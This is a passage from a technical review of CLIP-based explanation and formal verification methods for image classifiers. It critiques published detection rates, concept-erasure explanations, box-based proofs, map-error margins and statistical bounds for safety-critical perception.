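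The last row can't be right as it stands. Its total detection rate is 16.3%, but a total over all classes has to lie between the lowest and highest class rates, which are 50% and 100%, with an average of 74%. The 95.1% doesn't fit either, because the classes average 72% and only one exceeds 95.1%. For l∞ PGD, the totals match the class averages. In the introduction, Hu and colleagues claim about 80% detection accuracy for both adversarial and misclassified inputs, which doesn't agree with 16.3% or with the class averages. They attribute the low total to the small number of misclassified images, but a small sample can't push a total below every class.

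The per-class figures are weak evidence. A quarter of 163 is about 41 images, or about four per class, so a rate of 50% may mean one image out of two. For horses, the monitor accepts only 7.7% of the correct classifications and raises an alarm on the rest.

Roughly nine in ten alarms would also be false with either set of figures. The monitor's test set has about 1,210 correctly classified images and 41 misclassified ones. With the class averages, the monitor would catch about 30 mistakes and raise about 340 false alarms. With the published totals, it would catch about 7 mistakes and raise about 60 false alarms.

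Running CLIP alongside the classifier and raising an alarm whenever they disagree would do much better, catching at least 145 of the 163 mistakes in the full test set with only about 40 false alarms. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could do this but consider it too computationally demanding at run time, whereas their monitor needs only the map.

The paper's counts support a simpler option. The monitor could give the mapped vector to CLIP's caption-based head and raise an alarm when the head's answer differs from the ResNet18's. This also needs only the map and ten stored caption vectors. It would by definition catch all 84 head errors, and so at least 52% of the mistakes. Judging by the test with the damaged head, it would probably raise fewer than 150 false alarms among about 4,840 correctly classified images.

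All of these methods depend on CLIP being right. The researchers report that their version of CLIP is only 14.8% accurate when the brightness of the images changes. Their fault rule can only use images that CLIP classifies correctly, so it would have to ignore about six in seven of those images, even though a car's camera will encounter changes in light. The researchers also warn that people may choose the wrong concepts, that a good map needs feature spaces of similar size, and that results from one classifier and one dataset may not generalise.

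*Fighting AI with AI* (2025) includes the same ideas in a proposed toolkit for safety-critical systems. Its SemaLens component would use the map to CLIP to distinguish encoder faults from head faults. It would also check video against written requirements at run time and generate varied test images from text.

### Erasing a concept to see whether the head uses it

A heatmap can show that wheels register strongly in correctly classified trucks, but the ResNet18's head may not use whatever produces that result. Canizales and colleagues test this by erasing concepts from the mapped vector, mapping the result back, and running the head on it. If the prediction changes, the head depended on something the erasure removed.

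They look for two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while all the others stay. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction, no matter which of the others are erased. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is *wheels*, *road* and *trees*, and "truck" leads its only rival by 0.6 (the numbers here are invented). *Wheels* contributes 0.7 to this lead, *road* 0.5 and *trees* −0.4, so the lead would be −0.2 with all three erased. Erasing only *wheels* reduces the lead to −0.1 and changes the prediction, so {wheels} is a contrastive explanation. Erasing only *road* leaves a lead of 0.1, so the prediction doesn't change. {wheels} is also an abductive explanation, because if *wheels* is kept, the lead stays positive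 whether *road* and *trees* remain or not.

Three methods of erasure give different versions of the edited vector:

- *Ortho*, which the researchers propose, makes the smallest change to the vector that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves all other scores in the vocabulary unchanged.
- *SPLiCE* rewrites the vector as a combination of a few concept directions and deletes the erased ones. The rewriting alone often changed VGG19's predictions, so the researchers dropped this method for that network.
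- *LEACE* uses images with concept labels to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

*Ortho* has an exact formula. Let z be the vector, let the concept directions c₁, c₂, … be the columns of a matrix C, and let t list the scores that the edited vector should have. Then the edited vector is

r = z − C G⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. In two dimensions, let *wheels* be (1, 0), let *metallic* be (0.6, 0.8) and let z be (1, 0.5), which has a score of 1 for both. Simply removing the part of z along *wheels* would give (0, 0.5) and lower *metallic* to 0.4. *Ortho* gives (0, 1.25), where *metallic* still scores 1. To keep that score, it had to raise the second entry well above its original value, and the classifier's head will react to that as well.

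The formula also shows what a strength predicate leaves out. Erasing a set S subtracts (z · cᵢ)pᵢ for every concept i in S, where pᵢ is column i of CG⁺. If the return map is affine, the head is linear and nothing rescales the edited vector, each concept therefore makes a fixed contribution to the lead of one class over another:

contribution of concept i = (z · cᵢ)(pᵢ · h)

Here h combines the return map with the difference between the two classes' weights. The first factor is the concept's score in the image, and the second is the head's sensitivity to removing the concept. A strength predicate uses only concept scores, so two classifiers with the same encoder and map would give the same answer to *wheels* > *ears* on every image, even if one head relied on wheels and the other had zero sensitivity to them.

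### The monotonicity assumption

Confirming an abductive explanation requires trying every combination of the other concepts. With a vocabulary of 300 words and an explanation of 10, that is 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They then only need to erase all the other concepts together and run the head a single time.

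The assumption fails in the truck example. With only *road* left, the lead is 0.3, so {road} passes the quick check. But restoring *trees* lowers the lead to −0.1 and changes the prediction, so *road* alone is not enough. This can happen whenever a concept counts against the predicted class.

Using *Ortho*, the researchers took up to 50 of the most common explanations for a group of images, added ten random concepts one at a time, and checked after each addition whether the explanation still held. For abductive explanations, the prediction survived in 72% of the checks for cars that the ResNet18 classifies correctly, and in 65% for trucks that it misclassifies. Across all the groups they could test, the rates ranged from 53% to 99%. They take these rates as support for the assumption in a probabilistic sense. An engineer who reads "sufficient" as a guarantee would be misled, especially at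 the lower end of that range.

For *Ortho* with a linear head, the assumption seems unnecessary. Since the contributions add up, the worst case for an explanation is that, among the concepts outside it, all those that count against the class remain and the rest are absent. Checking this case takes one sum for each rival class, or nine for RIVAL10.

For contrastive explanations, Canizales and colleagues prove that the simplified check gives the same minimal sets as their definition, whether or not the head is monotonic. But one of their search methods starts from a large set and removes concepts one at a time as long as erasing the remaining ones still changes the prediction. Without monotonicity, this search can stop too early. For example, it would stop at a set of three concepts if erasing any two of them left the prediction unchanged, even if erasing just one of them would change it. Their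 exhaustive search over sets of one or two concepts doesn't have this problem.

### Explanations on RIVAL10 and EuroSAT

Canizales and colleagues test zero-shot CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on RIVAL10 and on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten land-use classes, using vocabularies of 150 to 300 common words. They study groups of images on which a classifier behaves the same way, such as all correctly classified cars, and count how many images each explanation applies to. They include only images whose prediction changes when the whole vocabulary is erased, since the others have no explanation in those words.

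A few short explanations usually cover a group. For the four groups in the main results, at least one erasure method needed no more than five explanations to cover every image. The most common explanations also tended to recur in both halves when the researchers split a group in two at random.

Many of these concepts are easy to understand. Erasing *civic* with LEACE changes the ResNet18's prediction for 88% of the correctly classified cars, presumably because CLIP connects the word with the Honda model. Erasing *taxi* changes the prediction for 70% of the trucks that the ResNet18 misclassifies. The definition only requires the prediction to change, however, so the ResNet18 doesn't necessarily classify these trucks correctly after the erasure.

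The results depend heavily on the erasure method, so a statement such as "the classifier depends on *civic*" is incomplete without the name of the method. Erasing *civic* from the cars changes 88% of predictions with LEACE but 47% with SPLiCE. With *Ortho*, the most common contrastive explanation for cars needs six concepts and applies to only 19% of them.

Some results on EuroSAT are hard to interpret. For images of annual crops, erasing *tennis*, *brown* or *box* with *Ortho* changes the ResNet18's prediction every time. *Brown* is a plausible concept for a field. *Tennis* might stand for flat rectangles seen from above, or its removal might disturb the vector enough to change almost any prediction. An engineer could find out by erasing random directions by the same amount and counting how often the prediction changes.

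The researchers asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro which concepts are relevant to each group. The explanations were more often plausible than implausible, but a significant share mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, which Canizales and colleagues note may be due to its poorer maps to and from CLIP rather than to the network's reasoning.

### When erasure is incomplete

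The test can miss the head's reliance on wheels if erasing *wheels* leaves most of the wheel information in the features, because the prediction may then stay the same. This could well happen, since the separately trained wheels detector still gave a high value after the erasure. The prediction may also change when the head does not use wheels, if the erasure or the return map alters something else. Unlike a strength predicate, a changed prediction is evidence that the head uses some of what the edit altered, though that may not be wheels.

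Canizales and colleagues also tried erasing concepts from the images themselves. They took contrastive explanations such as {sea, freight} for ships and used an image generator to replace the sea and freight with a white background, or the sea with dirt or grass. Erasing these concepts in CLIP's embedding space had changed the prediction, but 96% of the edited images kept their predicted class.

The researchers encoded the edited pictures and still got positive readings for the removed concepts. They conclude that the encoders may infer concepts from context. But the result is also consistent with the *sea* reading partly measuring *ship*. If so, an explanation that names the sea would describe a direction in the embedding, and the classifier might not need any water in the photograph.

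Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, connect a classifier to CLIP without a learned map. For each neuron, they take about 30 of the image patches that activate it most, embed them with a CLIP-type model and average the embeddings. An engineer can then search the neurons using text. A separate method estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction.

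Dreyer and colleagues examined how a ResNet50 recognises oxen by listing valid concepts, such as curved horns, and suspicious ones, such as palm trees, and comparing both lists with the neurons that mattered for the class. Some important neurons matched *palm tree*, *cart* and *Indian person*, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. An engineer can also see which neurons match neither list and inspect them by hand, whereas strength predicates don't show what the vocabulary misses. Dreyer and colleagues also found relevant neurons for background or spurious features, such as snow for "shovel", in each of 26 other ImageNet classes.

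They then tested the suspicion with generated pictures that contained the suspected objects but no ox. When a picture contained only one of these objects, its "ox" score was still easy to distinguish from the scores of real oxen (AUROC above 0.98). With a person, a cart and palm trees together, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five of the 1,000 classes for more than half of the pictures. Because this test changes the image, not the network, its result doesn't depend on how well anyone can erase a concept from a vector.

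## What a proof over the learned map establishes

Suppose a solver has searched a box of feature vectors and found no counterexample to the stop-sign rule:

stop sign > speed-limit sign ⟹ ¬predict(speed limit)

The engineer wants to conclude that the classifier never labels a stop sign as a speed limit. That conclusion is about photographs, but the solver only handled lists of 512 numbers. Four premises connect the two:

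1. The rule holds for every feature vector in the box. The solver has proved this.
2. The features of every photograph that matters lie in the box. An engineer can check this for any photograph in hand but has to assume it for all others.
3. If the direct readings rank "stop sign" above "speed-limit sign", so do the mapped readings. An engineer can measure how often this holds on a sample and has to assume it beyond the sample.
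4. If a photograph shows a stop sign, the direct readings rank "stop sign" above "speed-limit sign". This also requires measurement on a sample and an assumption beyond it.

For any photograph of a stop sign, the direct readings rank "stop sign" first (premise 4), and so do the mapped readings (premise 3). The features lie in the box (premise 2), so the classifier doesn't answer "speed limit" (premise 1).

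For a right-reasons check such as predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears, the reasoning runs the other way, from the prediction to the mapped readings, then to the direct readings, then to the wheels in the picture. A reading that ranks wheels too high therefore undermines the truck check, whereas the stop-sign rule is vulnerable to a reading that misses stop signs. The satisfaction rates that Mangal and colleagues measured on trucks mainly reveal misses. An engineer has to test pictures without wheels to find out whether *wheels* also reads high on them.

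### Photographs outside the box

Theorem 1 relates a set of images to exactly the feature vectors of those images, but a box drawn around data is a different set. The box includes vectors that no image produces, which can cause false counterexamples but can't make a proof wrong. It may also leave out the vectors of photographs that matter, and the proof doesn't cover those photographs.

Mangal and colleagues define the input scope as all images whose features fall in the box. This makes premise 2 true by definition, but the claim is then no longer about all images of stop signs. They present their boxes as approximations and call it an unsolved challenge to describe realistic images mathematically without including too much or leaving something out.

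The chance that a box misses a new image has a simple upper bound if the box runs from the smallest to the largest observed value of each feature. Suppose n images define the box and the new image comes from the same source. For any one feature, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n + 1 values, so it falls outside the old range with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 512 features, the chance that at least one falls outside is at most 1,024/(n + 1). RIVAL10 has about 2,600 images per class, which gives a bound of 39%. The true chance is probably much lower, since an unusual image tends to be extreme in several features at once, but lowering the bound to 1% would take about 102,000 images per class. It is easier to draw the box around the training images and count how many test images fall outside it.

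The boxes for zero-shot CLIP, which extend γ standard deviations either side of the class mean, have worse coverage, although Mangal and colleagues intend them to contain many embeddings of realistic images. If each of an embedding's 512 entries is roughly normally distributed, the average photograph has about 23 entries (4.6%) outside the largest box (γ = 2) and about 411 outside the smallest (γ = 0.25). Some photographs may still fit entirely in the largest box because the entries are correlated, but the smallest box probably contains none of the training images used to define it. If an engineer kept shrinking such a box until a proof succeeded, the proof might not cover any known photograph.

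The choice of images that define the box also matters for a safety rule. The A2 variant uses only images that the classifier labels correctly. An A2 box for "speed limit" would therefore be built without any of the stop signs that the classifier misread as speed limits, even though the rule is about those images.

Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with Audi's driving network. Static analysis can compute bounds certain to contain every possible feature vector, but these can be too wide to prove anything. The researchers instead used the range of values in the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They accept the proof only alongside a run-time monitor that warns when a feature leaves its range. They recommend this monitor even without a proof, since an unusual value may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions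 it was designed for. They also found that boxes were often too coarse, so they sometimes added bounds on the difference between neighbouring features. These bounds are linear, so the solver used for the ResNet18 could handle them too.

For the ResNet18, the monitor would need 1,024 comparisons per image. It replaces an assumption about future photographs with a check on each one, but the car still needs a safe fallback for when the check fails.

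A generator, instead of a box, can define the scope of a proof. Serrano and colleagues prove correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning for the pictures that their trained generator produces. Every point in their scope corresponds to a picture, so a person can look at any counterexample. However, the generator reproduces its training pictures imperfectly, with an average structural similarity of 0.823 on a scale where 1 means identical. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the simulators that companies already have for training and testing, so that a proof would cover everything the simulator can generate. Both approaches exclude vectors that correspond to no picture, but they still require the assumption that the generated pictures cover what a real camera will record.

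### How large a map error the proof can absorb

Premise 3 can hold even if the map is imperfect. If the solver proves the formula with a margin larger than the map's errors, the direct readings also satisfy the formula.

To see this, write the stop-sign rule in its equivalent form: whenever the head answers "speed limit", *speed-limit sign* reads at least as high as *stop sign*. Leaving ties aside, it then has the same shape as the truck check: if the head answers c, con₁ outranks con₂. Let D be the difference between the two concept directions, each scaled to length 1. Let z be CLIP's own embedding of an image, ẑ the mapped one, and e = ẑ − z the error. The result needs two numbers:

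- m is the smallest value of ẑ · D among the vectors in the box that the head labels c. This is the violation measure with its sign reversed.
- η is a number that e · D never exceeds on any image in the scope that the classifier labels c.

If m is larger than η, every such image satisfies con₁ > con₂ in the direct readings as well, because

z · D = ẑ · D − e · D ≥ m − η > 0

Only errors that favour con₁ count, since an error in the other direction makes the direct comparison safer than the mapped one.

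Here is a toy example. Let w₁ range from 1 to 3 and w₂ from 0 to 2, and let the head answer "speed limit" when w₂ is at least w₁. Let the mapped reading for *speed-limit sign* minus the one for *stop sign* be

w₂ − 0.8w₁

The vectors labelled "speed limit" form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), where the expression equals 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4. The margin m is therefore 0.2. If the map's error never exceeds 0.15, every image labelled "speed limit" has a direct difference of at least 0.05, so no image that CLIP classifies as a stop sign gets that label. If the error can reach 0.3, an image at (1, 1) could have a direct difference of −0.1, and the conclusion no longer follows.

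Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning for their misalignment budget, but they bound the length of the whole error vector, while only the part along D affects the comparison here. For the published ResNet18 map, the mean squared error of 0.963 per entry implies a typical error vector about 22 units long. If two concept directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, D has length 0.63, and the bound on the whole vector allows an error of 14 in the comparison. If the errors are equally large in all directions, the typical error along D is only 0.62.

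Even an error of 0.62 requires a substantial margin. If the errors are also normally distributed around zero, one image in twenty has an error above 1.0 in con₁'s favour. Under the same assumption of equal spread, the direct difference z · D has a standard deviation of 1.3 across RIVAL10. To cover 95% of images, the solver would have to prove the formula with a margin of about 1.0, or three quarters of that standard deviation. Most of the published proof attempts failed even without a margin.

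### Why the error bound comes from a sample

η has to hold for every image in the scope. To prove such a bound, a verifier would have to analyse both image encoders, which is what the learned map exists to avoid. In practice, an engineer measures the error on sample images and estimates how often new images will exceed the chosen η.

Suppose none of the 502 truck images in the RIVAL10 test set exceeds η. If a share p of all such images did, the chance of seeing none in 502 independent draws would be (1 − p)⁵⁰², which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of such images exceed η. In general, when n images show no failure, the bound is about 3/n.

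The bound holds only for new images drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't extend to photographs taken in snow or with another camera. It also doesn't limit how large the rare errors can be. Testing 10,000 images without a failure would lower the bound to 0.03%, but no finite sample would lower it to zero, and the transfer result needs a bound that holds without exception. Combining the transfer result with a sampled η therefore gives a statistical conclusion, even though the solver's part is exact.

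*AutoSpec* (2024), which presents a method for generating specifications automatically, derives a similar guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality. It counts an error when an example satisfies the specification's input condition but violates the output condition. With confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by at most

√(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

for N independent examples. With 502 images and 95% confidence, this comes to 5.5 percentage points. That is far looser than 0.6%, but the formula also works when some examples fail.

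Both bounds apply to one specification that the engineer has fixed in advance. If the engineer wants a bound that holds for all 72 truck predicates at once, each predicate needs a stricter confidence level, which raises the bound after no failures from 0.6% to 1.4%. The calculation no longer applies if the engineer picks the predicates based on their results on the same images, so the final check needs fresh images.

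For the truck check, the sample also has to include images that the classifier wrongly labels "truck", because η covers every image given that label. The ResNet18 makes 163 mistakes on the test set. If they are spread evenly over the ten labels, about 16 of them are images wrongly labelled "truck". Finding no large error among those 16 only bounds the rate of large errors on such images at 17%. Large errors are most likely on these images, because the map receives the same features that the head misclassified.

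### When the encoder misreads the sign

Suppose the encoder gives a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker across it the same features as a photograph of a real speed-limit sign, (1, 2) in the toy example. The head outputs "speed limit" for both, since 2 is larger than 1. The mapped difference is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 for both, so *speed-limit sign* reads higher than *stop sign*. The rule only restricts images on which *stop sign* reads higher, so it holds here even though the head misclassifies the stop sign.

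The solver's proof is correct about this photograph, whose features lie inside the box. CLIP's encoder may well recognise the stop sign, in which case the direct readings agree with what people see. But the mapped readings don't match the direct ones. If the direct difference is −0.5, the map's error is 1.7, far above the proved margin of 0.2.

Both photographs have the features (1, 2). Predictions and mapped readings depend on an image only through its features, so every Con_spec formula built from them has the same truth value for both photographs, and rewriting the rule doesn't help. A formula that is false when the stop sign is classified as "speed limit" would also be false for the real speed-limit sign. A more flexible map wouldn't help either, because its input would still be (1, 2) for both.

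A rule on mapped readings therefore tests the head against the encoder's features. It can expose a head that outputs "speed limit" for features that rank as a stop sign under the map and the captions, but it can't detect the error if the encoder has already given an image of a stop sign the features of a speed-limit sign.

Adversarial attacks produce something close to the extreme case of two photographs with exactly the same features. Hu and colleagues attacked the RIVAL10 test images with l∞ PGD and collected those that the ResNet18 then wrongly labelled as trucks. Although these images came from other classes, most of the truck predicates held for them in the mapped readings, so many of the wrong answers would have passed a right-reasons check. Comparisons between concepts unrelated to trucks looked different and more random. The researchers' run-time monitor depends on such differences,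 which would disappear if the features matched exactly.

The problem is correlated failures. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) discusses statistical guarantees for systems whose formulas include a perception component's output. It considers a statement about that component alone sufficient only if its failures are uncorrelated with failures elsewhere in the system. Suppose the head misreads 1% of stop signs and the mapped readings rank 1% of them wrongly. If these errors were independent, they would coincide on one stop sign in 10,000. Because the head and the readings share an encoder, the errors could coincide on one in 100, and the rule would then hold for every stop sign the car misreads.

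Cheng and colleagues' recogniser also takes late features as its input, so it has the same weakness. Their guarantee of 1 − γ partly accounts for this, but γ is the share of all images that have the property and that the recogniser misses, so it is small for any rare property. If 1% of a car's images show a stop sign, a recogniser that misses every one of them has γ = 0.01, and the guarantee is still 99%. Dividing γ by the share of images that have the property gives a more useful figure, the miss rate, which is 100% in this example.

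They also require the network's output to be safe on every training image that has the property but that the recogniser misses. An engineer with a CLIP-based rule could do the same by collecting the stop-sign photographs whose mapped readings rank *speed-limit sign* first and checking the classifier's answer on each. The rule exempts these photographs, so only a test can cover them.

Another option is to take the mapped readings from an earlier layer. Photographs with the same final features may still differ there, and the rule then tests every layer after that point. However, the head becomes non-linear, which makes it harder to verify, and the map may be slightly worse.

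### What validation at 95% can support

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge much of this and call their assumptions strong. They claim soundness only relative to the readings, and they would leave out concepts that CLIP represents badly, which might include traffic signs.

They address map errors by validating the mapped readings directly. This is a reasonable simplification, because it replaces premises 3 and 4 with the single premise that mapped readings agree with people's judgments, and η no longer has to be estimated. The test also groups images by their true class, so an image of a truck that the encoder represents as a dog rightly counts against the mapped readings.

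But their 95% filter on the training images is too lax for the purpose. The ResNet18 is right on 96.73% of the test images. Suppose a mapped reading is wrong on exactly the images the classifier gets wrong. It would then average 96.73% accuracy and pass in a typical class, and a safety rule built on it would exempt every mistake the classifier makes. It would pass even more easily on the training images, where mistakes are probably rarer. An engineer who wants to rule out failures that occur on 3% of images needs readings with an error rate well below 3%, and should report their accuracy separately for the images the classifier gets wrong.

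Some statistical component is hard to avoid in any approach. Serrano and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify "the classifier recognises pedestrians correctly" in a way a verifier could use, and they say their own generator adds an empirical element to the analysis. CLIP-based proofs therefore can't be dismissed simply because they depend on measurements. It is more useful to ask what the proof adds once an engineer has made those measurements.

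### Compared with testing on photographs

With labelled photographs of stop signs, an engineer can ignore the concepts and count how many the classifier labels "speed limit". A proof can't improve on this estimate. If the rule holds throughout the box and the classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit", then either the photograph's features lie outside the box or its mapped readings fail to rank *stop sign* first. A premise therefore fails whenever the classifier makes this mistake, so on any sample the premises fail at least as often as the classifier does.

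As an invented example, suppose the classifier misreads two of 1,000 photographs of stop signs. Suppose also that 30 others have features outside the box, and that the mapped readings rank 15 wrongly, including the two misread signs. Counting the misread signs directly gives a failure rate of 0.2%. Using the proof, the engineer can only say that the rate in the sample is at most 4.5%.

An engineer can also test the rule itself while the classifier runs, as Mangal and colleagues suggest. Once the features are available, the mapped comparison takes only 512 multiplications, so a car could evaluate the rule on every image and raise an alarm when the rule fails. The proof guarantees that the alarm will never go off for an image inside the box, but it doesn't apply outside the box, where the check still works. Neither the check nor the proof detects the stop sign with the sticker, because the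 rule holds for that photograph.

The proof covers every combination of features in the box, however rare. A test on 502 photographs can't rule out an exception rate of up to 0.6%, and that bound no longer applies if conditions change. The proof remains valid in fog or under attack for any image whose features stay in the box, but it guarantees only a relation between predictions and mapped readings. If fog makes the readings unreliable, the relation still holds, but the engineer learns little about stop signs from the rule. To benefit from the proof in new conditions, the engineer needs evidence that the readings are reliable there too.

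The proof may be most useful when an engineer keeps the encoder and changes only the head. The learned map and the mapped readings depend only on the encoder, and so does the box if the engineer draws it around images grouped by their true class. The engineer can then validate all three once and check each new head in seconds, without collecting more photographs. To reuse η as well, the engineer should measure it on all images in the scope, because each new head may label a different set of them "speed limit". The engineer could also compare the heads on a test set, but the solver might find a fault that none of the test photographs triggers.

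### High readings and the head's use of a concept

If premises 2 to 4 hold and the solver has proved predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears, then the pictures that the classifier labels "truck" show wheels more strongly than ears. This doesn't establish whether the head relies on the wheels, or even whether the proof depends on the head.

An engineer can check whether a proof depends on the head by deleting the nine class constraints and running the solver again. If wheels > ears still holds throughout the box, it holds there for every possible head, and predict(frog) ⟹ wheels > ears would also be true. The earlier toy proof about octagonal and round signs does depend on the head, because deleting the class constraint brings back the corner (1, 2), where the comparison fails.

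Even when a proof shows that a concept is necessary for predicting a class, the head may not use that concept. If the head recognises trucks by the road beneath them, and the map gives the road feature a positive weight in the reading for *wheels*, then requiring the head to predict "truck" raises that reading and helps the proof succeed.

Canizales and colleagues test the head's use of a concept by erasing it and running the head again. Their *Ortho* method would also allow a proof over a box, because it changes the vector linearly as long as nothing rescales the result, and the map back to the classifier's features is affine. The engineer would compare two versions of each feature vector. Both are mapped to CLIP's space and back, but only one has *wheels* erased. For each version, the head outputs *truck* when nine linear inequalities in the original features hold. A solver can then search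 the box for a vector that satisfies all 18. If there is none, erasing *wheels* removes the truck label from every vector in the box that would otherwise have it.

This would be a proof about what the head uses, which a strength predicate can't provide. Sending both versions through CLIP's space also prevents the engineer from mistaking errors of the return map for effects of the erasure. The proof would still depend on how cleanly the edit removes *wheels*, and the evidence for clean removal is modest so far. Any solution the solver finds is a feature vector that keeps the truck label after the erasure. The engineer can then look for real photographs with similar features and see what else they have in common.
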